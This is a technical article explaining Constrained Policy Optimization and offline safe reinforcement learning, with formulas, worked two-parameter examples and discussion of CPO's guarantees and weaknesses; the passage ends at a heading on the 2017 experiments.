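# Constrained Policy Optimization and offline safe reinforcement learning

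## Learning under a cost limit, with and without new experience

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns to make a sequence of decisions by trying to maximize a numerical reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a cost, which measures harm or risk and must stay under a limit. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced an algorithm of the same name (CPO), which learns by trial and error while trying to keep the expected cost under the limit at every update. In offline safe reinforcement learning, the agent pursues the same goal without trial and error, learning only from a fixed set of recorded experience, and most methods keep it close to the recorded behaviour.

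### States, actions and returns

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a suite of simulated environments for testing safe reinforcement learning. In a typical task, a small wheeled robot has to reach a marked spot on a cluttered floor without driving through hazard zones. At each time step the robot is in some state s, which includes its position, speed and sensor readings. It takes an action a, here a command to its wheels. It then receives a reward r, for instance for moving toward the spot, and enters a new state. The robot chooses its actions using a policy π, which gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. An episode is one run from start to finish, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in that run.

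The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. Where the robot starts, what it does and how the world responds are all partly random, so the usual measure of a policy is its expected return, J(π).

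The value V(s) is the expected return from state s onward if the robot follows π. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the robot takes action a in state s and then follows π. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better action a is than the policy's average choice in that state. If the robot is in front of a hazard zone in a state with value 5, and steering left leads to an expected return of 7, then steering left has an advantage of 2, and a learning algorithm will make it more likely.

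The discounted state distribution, d^π, records where a policy spends its time:

d^π(s) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s | π)

The sum adds the probabilities of being in state s at each step t, with earlier steps weighted more, and the factor 1 − γ makes the values for all states add up to one. A robot that follows the left wall and one that follows the right wall have quite different distributions, even if they earn the same return. Data from one robot therefore contain little about the states the other visits. This causes most of the difficulty in learning from data collected by another policy.

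### A limit on the average cost

Now add a cost. In Safety Gym the default is simple: the cost is 1 at any step where the robot does something unsafe, such as entering a hazard zone, and 0 otherwise. The expected total cost J_C(π), or cost return, works just like the expected return, with costs in place of rewards. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a decision problem of this kind together with a cost limit d (not to be confused with the distribution d^π). The task is to

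maximize J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

A problem can have several costs, each with its own limit, values and advantages. An action with a positive cost advantage leads to a higher expected cost than the policy's average choice in that state. Some researchers leave out the discount and add up the costs over an episode of fixed length.

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, argues for a constraint on unsafe behaviour instead of a penalty subtracted from the reward for each unsafe step. Nobody can work out before training which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns to drive through hazards, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. With a constraint, the designer chooses the acceptable cost and the algorithm handles the trade-off between reward and safety. The designer still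 has to specify the right cost function, and an agent that obeys a badly chosen one can be dangerous. The paper acknowledges this objection and replies that methods for learning rewards from human judgements could learn costs too.

The limit in a CMDP applies to the average cost over episodes, not to the cost of each episode or state. With a limit of 25, a policy satisfies the constraint even if it incurs no cost in nine episodes out of ten and a cost of 250 in the tenth. *Saute RL* (2022) reports the episode costs of several algorithms during training on a task where a simulated car drives to a goal. Under CPO the mean cost was 16.75, but one episode in ten had a cost of 53 or more, and one in a hundred had a cost of 73 or more.

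*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares the expected-cost limit, used by CPO and many other well-known algorithms, with stricter formulations that require every episode, or every single step, to stay within its budget with probability 1. A policy that keeps each episode under d also keeps the average under d, but a policy can keep the average under d while some episodes exceed it. The average is popular partly because expected cost has the same mathematical form as expected reward, which makes it easy to combine the two in one formula with a weight between them.

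### The Lagrangian method

That formula is the basis of the most common approach to CMDPs. The Lagrangian method replaces the constrained problem with a single objective:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

The weight λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is zero or positive. For a given λ the term λd is a constant, so improving the policy just means maximizing reward minus λ times cost. After each round of this, the algorithm adjusts the multiplier:

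λ ← max(0, λ + K(J_C(π) − d))

Here K is a step size. With K = 0.01, a limit of 25 and a measured cost of 40, the multiplier rises by 0.15. If the cost later falls to 10, the multiplier falls by 0.15, though never below zero. OpenAI explains the idea with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. Ordinary reinforcement learning fixes the fine in advance, so reckless driving may be profitable if trips pay enough. The Lagrangian method instead fixes the acceptable collision rate and raises the fine until the car meets that rate.

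The multiplier λ responds late, because it keeps rising as long as the cost exceeds the limit and starts to fall only after the cost has dropped below it. By then the penalty may be far too high, so the policy becomes overcautious, λ falls, and the cost climbs past the limit again. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, saw this overshoot or oscillation in a majority of the Safety Gym environments. Proofs that the method converges assume that the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy, so training can pass through many policies that break the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

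Control engineers would call the standard update integral control, because it responds only to the accumulated error. Stooke and colleagues added two terms, one proportional to the current excess cost and one that reacts when the cost is rising. In their experiments, the first damped most of the oscillation, and the second could prevent the overshoot. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a controller that also estimates outside disturbances, and treats the older updates as special cases of it. Its tests, like nearly all in this field, took place in simulation.

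CPO does not carry a multiplier along from one update to the next. It solves a small constrained problem afresh each time, looking only at policies near the current one. "Near" needs a definition, and the usual measure is the KL divergence. In a given state, the divergence of a new policy π′ from an old policy π is

D_KL(π′‖π) = Σₐ π′(a|s) log(π′(a|s) / π(a|s)).

The divergence between two policies is zero when they agree and grows as they differ more. If the old policy steers left or right with equal probability, a new policy that goes left 60% of the time has a divergence of about 0.02, and one that goes left 90% of the time has a divergence of about 0.37. Swapping the two policies generally changes the number. If the new policy ever takes an action that the old one never takes, the divergence is infinite. To compare whole policies, CPO averages the divergence over the states that the current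 policy visits.

### Where the data come from

*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) sorts algorithms by whose experience the agent learns from. An on-policy method, such as CPO, improves the current policy with data that policy has just collected, then uses the improved policy to collect more. An off-policy method also keeps the data from its earlier policies and learns from the whole growing store. An offline method learns from a fixed dataset, and the new policy acts in the world only after training is over.

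The policy that produced an offline dataset is called the behaviour policy, written π_β. It may be a mixture, and it is often not known exactly. Medical records, for example, contain the decisions of many physicians. The constrained problem is the same in online and offline learning. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use one CMDP for both, but the offline agent has to solve it with trajectories from unknown policies.

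The choice of data also affects who is harmed by mistakes. On-policy and off-policy methods let partly trained policies act, so mistakes during training can damage the machine or injure people nearby. OpenAI points out that a factory robot arm may flail at random at the start of training and hit someone. In medicine, Levine and colleagues rule out treating patients with a partly trained policy. Offline training adds no new harm, because any harm in the records has already happened. The new policy's own mistakes occur only after it is deployed, when they affect the people who use it.

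Offline learning has a difficulty of its own, and it shows up in the critic. A critic is a learned function, usually a neural network, that predicts the future reward or future cost of an action in a state. In other words, it estimates Q. To train a reward critic, a typical algorithm takes a recorded step from state s to state s′ and moves its estimate of Q(s, a) toward

r + γQ(s′, a′),

where a′ is the action that the new policy would take in s′. But the dataset may contain no example of a′ in that state. Such an action is out-of-distribution, and the critic's figure for it is a guess, which the update then copies into the estimate for the step before. Maximizing makes matters worse, since the policy drifts toward exactly those actions that the critic happens to overrate. With a cost critic the dangerous error runs the other way: an unfamiliar action looks cheap, and the policy takes it.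 An agent that could interact with the world would soon find out. An offline agent does not find out until deployment.

Researchers call this mismatch between the data a model learned from and the situations it later meets distribution shift. It affects states as well as actions, because one unusual action can take the robot to a part of the floor that the data never covered. Levine and colleagues illustrate the effect with a 2011 result by Ross and colleagues. Suppose an agent learns by imitation from a dataset that gives the best action for every state it contains, and the agent errs with probability ε in states like those. The best possible bound on its expected mistakes over an episode of H steps then grows with H²ε, because one mistake can lead to unfamiliar states where it keeps making more. If the agent can visit new states under its own policy and learn the best actions there, the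 bound grows only with Hε. For 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, these terms are 10 and 0.1.

*Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that policies trained by running an ordinary off-policy algorithm on a fixed dataset can fail catastrophically, while pure imitation largely avoids distribution shift but often cannot do better than the policy it copies. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) links the field's caution to its usual aim of deploying the learned policy directly as the final decision rule, with no later interaction to correct its errors. Most methods therefore use behaviour regularization, a penalty or limit that keeps the new policy close to the behaviour policy π_β.

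### Two meanings of "safe"

"Safe" can mean that the agent causes few violations while it learns, or that the finished policy keeps to the limit once it is in use. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) lists training-time safety and deployment safety as separate requirements that call for different methods. Ray and colleagues measure the two separately, using the average cost per episode for the finished policy and the cost rate for training. The cost rate is the total cost of the whole run divided by the number of steps. A robot that crashes for a week before learning to drive safely would have a good final policy but a high cost rate. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that a run with wild swings in cost can have the same cost rate as a steady one.

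The two aims can also conflict. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that cautious exploration may keep an agent from finding a faster or safer route to its goal. Some actions look dangerous only because the agent knows little about them, and it has to try them to learn otherwise.

Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe safety during both learning and operation as a longstanding goal that existing approaches struggle to reach. CPO aims for both by trying to keep every policy it runs, including the final one, near the cost limit, but it can learn only by running unfinished policies. Offline methods cause no violations during training because they run no policies then, but to make the deployed policy safe they must rely on cost estimates from data they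 did not collect.

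## How CPO changes a policy at each step

CPO improves a policy through many small updates. Before each update, the current policy π acts and produces a batch of trajectories. CPO must then use that batch to choose a new policy π′ that earns more reward and keeps the cost under the limit, even though π′ has never acted. Achiam and colleagues start from an exact formula for the difference in return between two policies, then replace the one part that cannot be estimated from the batch.

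### The difference between two policies

The formula, the performance-difference identity, comes from Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*:

J(π′) − J(π) = 1/(1 − γ) · E[A^π(s, a)], with s from d^π′ and a from π′

Here E stands for an average over the states the new policy visits and the actions it takes there, and the advantages are the old policy's. If the new policy's actions are on average 0.05 better than the old policy's usual choice and γ is 0.99, the new return is higher by 5. The same identity holds for costs, with cost advantages in place of reward advantages.

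The proof is short. Follow π′ along one trajectory, and at each step write down

rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ),

where V is the old policy's value. This is the reward at that step plus the change in what the old policy could expect from there on, and on average it equals the advantage A^π(sₜ, aₜ). Now add these terms up with the usual discount. Nearly all the values cancel, because each step adds the value of the next state and the following step subtracts it again. Only the return of the trajectory minus V(s₀) remains, and the average of that over many trajectories is J(π′) − J(π). The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears because d^π′ rescales the weights of the steps to add up to one.

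The difficult term is d^π′, which describes how often the new policy π′ visits each state. It depends on π′ in a complicated way, since one different action early in an episode can change every later state. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) point out in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* that if π′ had an average advantage of zero or more in every state, the return could not fall, whichever states π′ visited. But with estimated advantages and a neural network, the average will usually be negative in some states, and whether the return falls then depends on how often π′ visits them.

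CPO could measure d^π′ by running each candidate policy, but an unsafe candidate would do damage before its cost was measured. The alternative is to estimate a candidate's cost from another policy's data, which Achiam and colleagues describe as a known hard problem. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), a later variant of CPO, has the same problem because its trajectories come only from the current policy, so it cannot evaluate the return or the constraint for any other policy.

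### Keeping the old states

CPO's way around this is to keep the old policy's states and change only the actions. The resulting approximation, or surrogate, for the return is

L(π′) = J(π) + 1/(1 − γ) · E[A^π(s, a)], with s from d^π and a from π′.

The surrogate for the cost return, L_C(π′), has the same form. The states in the batch come from d^π because π visited them. The recorded actions came from π rather than π′, so CPO multiplies each recorded advantage by the ratio π′(a|s)/π(a|s), as *TRC* (2023) describes. If the old policy took an action half the time in a given state and the new one would take it 60% of the time, CPO multiplies that action's advantage by 1.2.

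The derivation needs fresh data from the current policy π because the states must follow d^π and the advantages must compare each action with what π would do on average. In a batch from an earlier policy, the states would follow the wrong distribution and the advantages would be relative to that earlier policy.

The surrogate leaves out the combined effect of reaching a state more often and acting differently there. Suppose a robot turns into a side passage in 10% of episodes, and once inside it drives fast 10% of the time, at a cost of 10. Ignoring the discount, its expected cost is 0.1. A new policy raises both probabilities to 20%, so the true cost becomes 0.4. The surrogate adds 0.1 for the extra turns, assuming the old speed, and 0.1 for the extra speed, assuming the old number of turns, for a total of 0.3. The missing 0.1 is the cost of the extra fast driving during the extra turns.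 If both probabilities rise only to 15%, the true cost is 0.225 and the surrogate is 0.2, so halving the change cuts the error to a quarter.

In general, the surrogate has the same value and slope as the true return at the current policy, and its error grows roughly with the square of the change in policy. Schulman and colleagues explain that the surrogate accounts for the first time the new policy acts differently from the old one, but not for further differences in the states that follow. Because the slopes match, a small enough step that improves the surrogate also improves the return, but the slope alone does not determine how small the step must be.

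Relying on the old states has another drawback, which Kakade and Langford noticed in ordinary policy-gradient methods. A policy gets little information about states it rarely visits, even if a much better policy would spend most of its time there. In their two-state example, the policy initially spends 20% of its time in one state. As it improves its behaviour in the other state, that share drops as low as one in ten million, and learning stalls for a long time. CPO also weights states by how often the current policy visits them, so its update doesn't prevent this.

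### How wrong the surrogate can be

To find out how far a step can safely go, Achiam and colleagues bound the surrogate's error. They first measure the change in behaviour by the total variation distance D_TV, which in a given state is half the sum of |π′(a|s) − π(a|s)| over all actions. A robot that steers left 60% of the time instead of 50% has a distance of 0.1 from its old policy. Corollary 1 of the paper then gives a lower bound on the new return, and Corollary 2 an upper bound on the new cost:

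J(π′) ≥ L(π′) − 2γε/(1 − γ)² · E[D_TV]

J_C(π′) ≤ L_C(π′) + 2γε_C/(1 − γ)² · E[D_TV]

D_TV is averaged over the states that the old policy visits. The number ε is the largest absolute value, across all states, of the average advantage of the new policy's actions, and ε_C is the same quantity for cost. Both are zero when the two policies agree, because the average advantage of a policy's own actions is zero in every state.

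The first part of the proof bounds the surrogate's error. This error comes only from using the wrong state distribution, so it is at most the shift in that distribution multiplied by the largest average advantage in any state. The second part, which the paper presents as a new result, bounds the shift by 2γ/(1 − γ) times the average of D_TV. The combined bound has two factors of 1/(1 − γ). One reflects how long a changed action can influence later states, and the other comes from the identity, where it converts an average per step into a total.

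Corollary 3 replaces total variation with the KL divergence. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, states that D_TV is at most √(D_KL/2), and it follows that

E[D_TV] ≤ √(½ D̄_KL(π′‖π)),

where the bar marks an average over the old policy's states. For the robot that goes from 50% to 60%, the divergence is about 0.02 and the right-hand side is about 0.1, almost exactly the true distance.

Schulman and colleagues already had a similar bound for the return, but it used the largest divergence in any state. A batch of data is not enough to determine this maximum, because most states never appear in the batch. Their practical algorithm, TRPO, therefore limited the average divergence instead, which they called a heuristic. The newer bound justifies limiting the average because it uses the average divergence directly. However, its constants ε and ε_C still involve a maximum over all states, so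 a batch is not enough to compute the whole bound.

### From a guarantee to a trust region

An algorithm could use these bounds directly by maximizing the lower bound on the return while keeping the upper bound on the cost at or below d. If the first policy met the limit, every later one would too, and the return would never fall. Leaving the policy unchanged would always be permitted, so each step would have at least one valid choice.

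Such an algorithm would hardly move. With the discount factor of 0.995 that Achiam and colleagues used in their experiments, 1/(1 − γ)² is 40,000, so even a slight change in behaviour carries a huge allowance for error. CPO drops the allowance and limits the size of the step:

maximize E[A^π(s, a)]

subject to J_C(π) + 1/(1 − γ) · E[A_C^π(s, a)] ≤ d

and D̄_KL(π′‖π) ≤ δ,

with states from d^π and actions from π′. The last line defines the trust region, and δ sets its size; the paper used 0.01. As an illustration of the cost line, take a current cost return of 20, a limit of 25 and γ = 0.99. The new policy's average cost advantage may then be at most 0.05.

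Every term in this problem depends on the current policy, so CPO needs fresh data at each step to estimate the cost return J_C(π) and the reward and cost advantages, and to sample the states over which it averages the divergence. Because CPO drops the allowance, a policy can satisfy the constraint in the second line and still exceed the true limit, by an amount that the theory bounds only loosely.

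Schulman and colleagues had already replaced the penalty with a trust region for problems without a cost limit. The penalty that their theory recommended led to tiny steps, and they found it hard to choose a smaller one that worked reliably. They compared the two approaches on simulated robots that learned to swim, hop and walk. A method with a fixed penalty, tuned by trying a range of values, did well on the easier tasks but never produced a hopping or walking gait that moved forward. TRPO, with δ fixed at 0.01, solved all the tasks. These results support using a trust region to choose a step size, but because the tasks had no costs, they do not show how well it keeps a policy within a cost limit.

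### The problem that CPO actually solves

A neural network policy has thousands of parameters, and the update above is too hard to solve for them directly. For small steps CPO uses simpler approximations. Let x be the change in the parameters. Then CPO solves

maximize gᵀx

subject to c + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ.

The vector g is the gradient of the reward objective, which lists how fast the objective rises with each parameter. The product gᵀx is the sum of each entry times the change in that parameter. The vector b is the corresponding gradient for cost. The number c = J_C(π) − d is the current policy's cost minus the limit d, so it is negative when the cost is below the limit. CPO estimates g, b, c and the matrix H from the fresh batch.

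CPO uses linear approximations of the objective and the cost. It uses a quadratic approximation of the KL divergence, because the divergence and its gradient are both zero at the current policy. The matrix H contains the quadratic coefficients. It is the Fisher information matrix, and it accounts for the fact that some parameters affect the policy's behaviour far more than others. The trust region becomes an ellipsoid that is longest in the directions where the behaviour changes least. Schulman and colleagues measure the divergence from the old policy to the new one, and Achiam and colleagues measure it from new to old, but both directions give the same quadratic approximation.

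CPO solves the problem through its dual, an equivalent problem with one unknown for each constraint instead of one for each parameter. With a single cost limit there are two. The multiplier ν is the weight on cost, the same role that λ had in the Lagrangian method. The multiplier μ belongs to the trust region and sets the length of the step. (Achiam and colleagues write λ for μ.) With the shorthand q = gᵀH⁻¹g, r = gᵀH⁻¹b and s = bᵀH⁻¹b, the dual is to

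minimize (q − 2νr + ν²s)/(2μ) − νc + μδ over ν ≥ 0 and μ > 0,

and the solution gives the step

x = (1/μ) H⁻¹(g − νb).

For one constraint the paper gives an exact formula, so no search is necessary. If the cost limit affects the step, then

μ = √((q − r²/s)/(2δ − c²/s)) and ν = (r + μc)/s.

If it does not, ν is zero and μ = √(q/2δ). The paper's versions of these formulas have δ in place of 2δ, because its dual and its exact formula omit the factor ½ that it includes when stating the trust region.

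The remaining obstacle is computing H⁻¹. One of the networks that Schulman and colleagues trained to play Atari games had 33,500 parameters, so H would have had more than a billion entries. TRPO and CPO avoid computing the inverse by using the conjugate gradient method, which finds H⁻¹g approximately through a series of products of H with a vector. CPO finds H⁻¹b the same way. Schulman and colleagues say that such an update takes only slightly more computation than the gradient alone. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives a less favorable assessment, because each round of conjugate gradients requires another product with H, and the total computation grows with the size of the policy and of the batch.

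### An example with two parameters

Suppose a policy has two parameters and H is the identity matrix, so the trust region is a circle. Let the reward gradient be g = (1, 0) and the cost gradient be b = (1, 1). Raising the first parameter increases both reward and cost, and raising the second increases only cost. With δ = 0.02, the step can be at most √(2δ) = 0.2 long.

Suppose first that the current policy is 0.1 below the limit, so c = −0.1. Without a cost limit, the best step would be (0.2, 0), which would raise the predicted cost by 0.2 and exceed the limit by 0.1. Here q = 1, r = 1 and s = 2, which gives μ ≈ 3.78 and ν ≈ 0.311, so CPO's step is about (0.182, −0.082). It raises the first parameter almost as much and lowers the second to offset the added cost. The predicted cost then equals the limit, and CPO keeps 91% of the gain in reward. Halving the original step to (0.1, 0) would also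 meet the limit but would keep only half the gain.

The same g, b and δ lead to very different steps as the excess cost changes:

| Excess cost c | Cost multiplier ν | Step | Predicted change in reward | Predicted excess after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0 | (0.2, 0) | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| −0.1 | 0.311 | (0.182, −0.082) | +0.182 | 0 |
| +0.2 | 1 | (0, −0.2) | 0 | 0 |
| +0.28 | 4 | (−0.12, −0.16) | −0.12 | 0 |
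| +0.3 | no solution | (−0.141, −0.141) | −0.141 | +0.017 |

At c = −0.3, no step inside the circle can reach the limit, so the cost does not affect CPO's update. At c = +0.2, the policy already violates the limit, but according to the linear prediction, an ordinary CPO update can still bring it back in one step. At c = +0.28, this is only just possible and requires giving up reward.

These predictions depend on good estimates. If the true b were (1, 1) but the estimate from the batch were (2, 2), then at c = +0.2 CPO would make too small a correction. It would take the step (0.082, −0.182), which leaves half the excess in place. Achiam and colleagues had a similar problem with their four-legged and humanoid robots. Their method of estimating advantages has a setting between 0 and 1 that controls the weight given to observed costs far in the future. At 1, the method greatly overestimated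 the size of the cost gradient, and CPO took unsafe steps. A value of 0.5 worked best, and 0.92 did nearly as well.

### When no step is good enough

In the last row of the table, the excess c is +0.3. Moving directly against b lowers the predicted cost fastest, but a step of length 0.2, the longest the trust region allows, lowers it by only 0.283, so no step inside the trust region meets the limit. This happens whenever c is positive and c²/s is greater than 2δ. Here c²/s is 0.045 and 2δ is 0.04.

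CPO then forgets about reward and takes the recovery step

x = −√(2δ/(bᵀH⁻¹b)) · H⁻¹b.

In the example, the recovery step is (−0.141, −0.141), which reduces the predicted excess from 0.3 to about 0.017. This continues the pattern in the table, because the ordinary step turns toward pure cost reduction as c approaches 0.283 from below and ν grows without limit. CPO therefore does not change direction abruptly when it switches to recovery.

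*Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (2021), which extends CPO to several agents, describes the recovery step as a TRPO step on the cost, and argues that recovery is easy because the trust region keeps each update small. That is reasonable for a policy that has just gone over the limit, but small updates also slow the recovery of a policy that starts training far above it. If the excess in the example were 3 instead of 0.3, CPO would need ten recovery steps before an ordinary update could bring the policy back within the limit, and the robot would exceed the limit while collecting the data for each of those steps.

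Later methods handle the conflict between reward and cost differently. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) adds the reward gradient to the recovery step, so that the agent still takes reward into account while reducing the cost. *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) builds the cost into the distance measure itself, replacing CPO's linear and quadratic constraints with a single quadratic one. It still uses CPO's cost-only step when the policy is unsafe.

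PCPO, a variant from 2020, first takes the full reward step and then moves to the nearest policy that meets the predicted limit. For c = −0.1, it would go to (0.2, 0) and then to (0.15, −0.05), which gains less reward than CPO's step. For c = +0.3, it would end at (−0.05, −0.25), which meets the predicted limit but lies outside the trust region, where the prediction is less reliable.

### Checking the step

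CPO runs a backtracking line search on each proposed step, whether it comes from the ordinary update or from recovery, because the linear and quadratic approximations may be inaccurate over the full length of the step. It checks the proposed policy's surrogate cost and KL divergence, computed without those approximations. If the policy fails the check, CPO shortens the step and tries again. OmniSafe, a software library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, tries up to 15 lengths by default, each 0.8 times the one before, so the last is about 4% of the original. If every attempt fails, the usual rule is to keep the old policy.

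The line search detects errors in the linear and quadratic approximations but not in the surrogate, because it uses the same batch, whose states come from the old policy. In the side passage example, the line search would compute a cost of 0.3, and the true cost of 0.4 could be measured only after running the new policy.

After an accepted step, the batch is out of date because the policy has changed, and with it the states it visits, the advantages, the excess cost and the matrix H. The 2026 robotics text describes the same cycle for TRPO, which fits the critic, discards the batch and collects fresh data. This takes a lot of data; each CPO update in the original experiments used a batch of 50,000 or 100,000 samples.

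### A margin for error

Because every stage involves some approximation, Achiam and colleagues add a safety margin, which they call cost shaping. CPO applies the limit to a larger cost,

C⁺ = C + Δ,

where Δ is never negative. If the total of C⁺ stays under the limit, the true cost does as well.

In their experiments, the true cost is 1 or 0, as in Safety Gym, and Δ is the estimated probability that the robot will soon enter an unsafe state. A small neural network makes this estimate, looking 5 steps ahead for a simple point-shaped robot and 20 steps ahead for the four-legged and humanoid ones. If a robot is outside the hazard zone but has an estimated 40% chance of entering it, its true cost is 0 and its shaped cost is 0.4. The shaped cost therefore rises before a violation occurs. It also gives CPO a smoother learning signal, since many states now have a cost between 0 and 1. The prediction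 network needs fresh data too, because the chance of entering the zone depends on the current policy, so the researchers retrain it at every update.

Researchers must use judgement to set the size of the margin. Achiam and colleagues gave Δ its full weight in most tasks, but they gave it a weight of 0.01 in the task where the four-legged robot collects apples and avoids bombs, and left it out of another task with very short episodes. Adding the margin kept the robots closer to the true limit, though CPO came near the limit even without it.

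### Fresh and stored multipliers

"Constrained Policy Optimization" compares CPO with a Lagrangian method that uses the same trust region and line search. Both methods step in the direction H⁻¹(g − νb), and with ν = 0.311 the Lagrangian method would take the same step as CPO in the example, (0.182, −0.082). They differ in how they set ν. The Lagrangian method stores its multiplier and adjusts it slightly after each batch, while CPO computes the value that the current batch requires and discards it after the step.

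Suppose the stored multiplier starts at zero and the policy is 0.1 below the limit. The Lagrangian method takes the step (0.2, 0) and exceeds the limit by 0.1. With a multiplier step size of 0.01, the value Achiam and colleagues used, the multiplier then rises by 0.001. If the excess stayed at 0.1, the multiplier would take more than 300 updates to reach 0.311. Real costs are often larger than in this example, so the multiplier can move faster in practice.

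The stored multiplier also lags when the cost falls. If a long violation has pushed it up to 1, and the cost has since fallen to 0.3 below the limit, the method takes the step (0, −0.2), which cuts the cost further but gains no reward. CPO would set ν to zero and take the full reward step.

*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) calls this delay "dual lag" and proposes a compromise in which the algorithm stores a multiplier but adds a temporary term whenever the policy exceeds the limit. The extra term is proportional to the excess divided by the squared length of the cost gradient. In the example with an excess of 0.3, it could add up to 0.15 at once, where the ordinary rule would add 0.003. Below the limit the extra term is zero, so it helps a policy get back under the limit but doesn't help keep it there. CPO's multiplier can do both, because it depends on where the proposed step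 would lead.

A fresh multiplier has the weakness of depending entirely on one batch. If the true excess is −0.1 but the estimate from an unusually lucky batch is −0.3, CPO sets ν to zero, takes the step (0.2, 0) and ends up 0.1 over the limit. A stored multiplier would change little after a single misleading batch. In *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Achiam (2021) writes that tests in Safety Gym exposed the limits of CPO and led him to work on stored multipliers again, with the added control terms that reduce their delay.

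## What CPO guarantees and how it has performed

Achiam and colleagues introduced CPO as a method with "guarantees for near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration". The claim rests on their Proposition 2. Suppose CPO finds a new policy π′ whose surrogate cost is at most the limit d and whose average KL divergence from the current policy is at most δ. The true cost return then satisfies

J_C(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γε_C/(1 − γ)².

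The new policy can exceed the limit by at most the second term, which comes from the error allowance that CPO leaves out of its update. As before, ε_C is the largest absolute value of the new policy's average cost advantage in any state.

### How large a violation the guarantee permits

With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the permitted excess over the cost limit is about 1,400 times ε_C. If each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost cannot exceed 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. Once ε_C passes about 0.07, the bound is therefore higher than any cost the robot could incur, whatever the limit. With a limit of 25, this happens at about 0.054. The 2017 experiments used γ = 0.995, which raises the multiplier to about 5,600 and the maximum cost to 200, so the bound exceeds the maximum cost once ε_C passes about 0.036.

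Such values of ε_C are easy to reach. Suppose that in one state beside a hazard zone, the new policy is 7 percentage points more likely to steer into it, and doing so adds one unsafe step. That state alone brings ε_C to 0.07, even if the robot almost never visits it.

Shrinking the trust region reduces the permitted excess only slowly, because the excess is proportional to the square root of δ. If ε_C stayed at 0.07, δ would have to be about 10,000 times smaller to reduce the permitted excess to 1. In practice ε_C would also shrink, because a policy that changes less has smaller average advantages, but learning would still be very slow.

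In practice, CPO's steps do far better than the worst case. The bound allows for a change in behaviour that sends the robot toward the states where the change does most harm, with effects that last as long as the discount factor permits, but few changes are like that. Proposition 1 of the same paper allows the return of a trust-region method to fall by an amount of the same form, yet Achiam and colleagues point out that such methods usually improve steadily. CPO's record on costs is similar. In the recent benchmarks described below, its average final cost exceeds a limit of 25 by less than 9 on every task. This is a good defence of the algorithm, but the evidence that it nearly satisfies its constraints comes from experiments, not from the worst-case bound.

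### What else has to be true

Proposition 2 applies only when some policy inside the trust region meets the predicted limit. If training starts with a policy whose cost is far above the limit, CPO takes recovery steps, which the proposition does not cover. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* derives a much weaker bound for the recovery steps of its own variant, guaranteeing only that the new cost is at most the current cost plus a worst-case term. A policy far over the limit may therefore still be far over it after a recovery step.

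A policy that starts out safe can also become unsafe during training. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to close a faucet, push a button and close a drawer without tipping over a coffee mug. The task changed every 2 million steps, and the cost was the tilt of the mug in degrees. CPO's cost rose sharply when the task first changed from the faucet to the button, although the rule about the mug stayed the same. It rose again when the button task returned.

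Over the whole sequence, CPO's total cost was still about 39% lower than PPO's, a popular algorithm that ignores costs. CPO completed 85% of tasks and PPO completed 89%. Two Lagrangian methods had lower costs but completed only 12% and 1%. Costs varied widely between runs and tasks, so the exact percentages mean little. But the spikes in cost show that a policy that was safe before a change may not be a safe starting point after it.

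Proposition 2 also assumes that the update is solved exactly, whereas CPO solves an approximation. The guarantee can still apply because the proof uses only the new policy's surrogate cost and its divergence from the old policy, and CPO's line search checks both without the linear and quadratic approximations. If the estimates are accurate, a step that passes these checks meets the proposition's conditions, even if it earns less reward than the best possible step.

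A bigger weakness is that the proposition treats the current cost and the advantages as known, while CPO estimates them from a batch. If a batch has 20 episodes whose costs have a standard deviation of 20, the average cost has a standard error of about 4.5, and a policy with a true cost of 28 will appear to meet a limit of 25 about a quarter of the time. CPO also aims for a predicted cost exactly at the limit whenever the limit affects the step. Even if its errors were small and equally likely in both directions, about half of the resulting policies would slightly exceed it.

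*Embedding Safety into RL* gives two reasons why CPO tends to oscillate around the cost limit in practice. CPO's estimates of the cost advantages are noisy, and the limit has no influence on the update until the policy is already close to it.

Finally, the guarantee applies to average cost, so a policy whose average stays within the limit can still have rare episodes with very high cost, which may matter most to the designer.

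### The 2017 experiments

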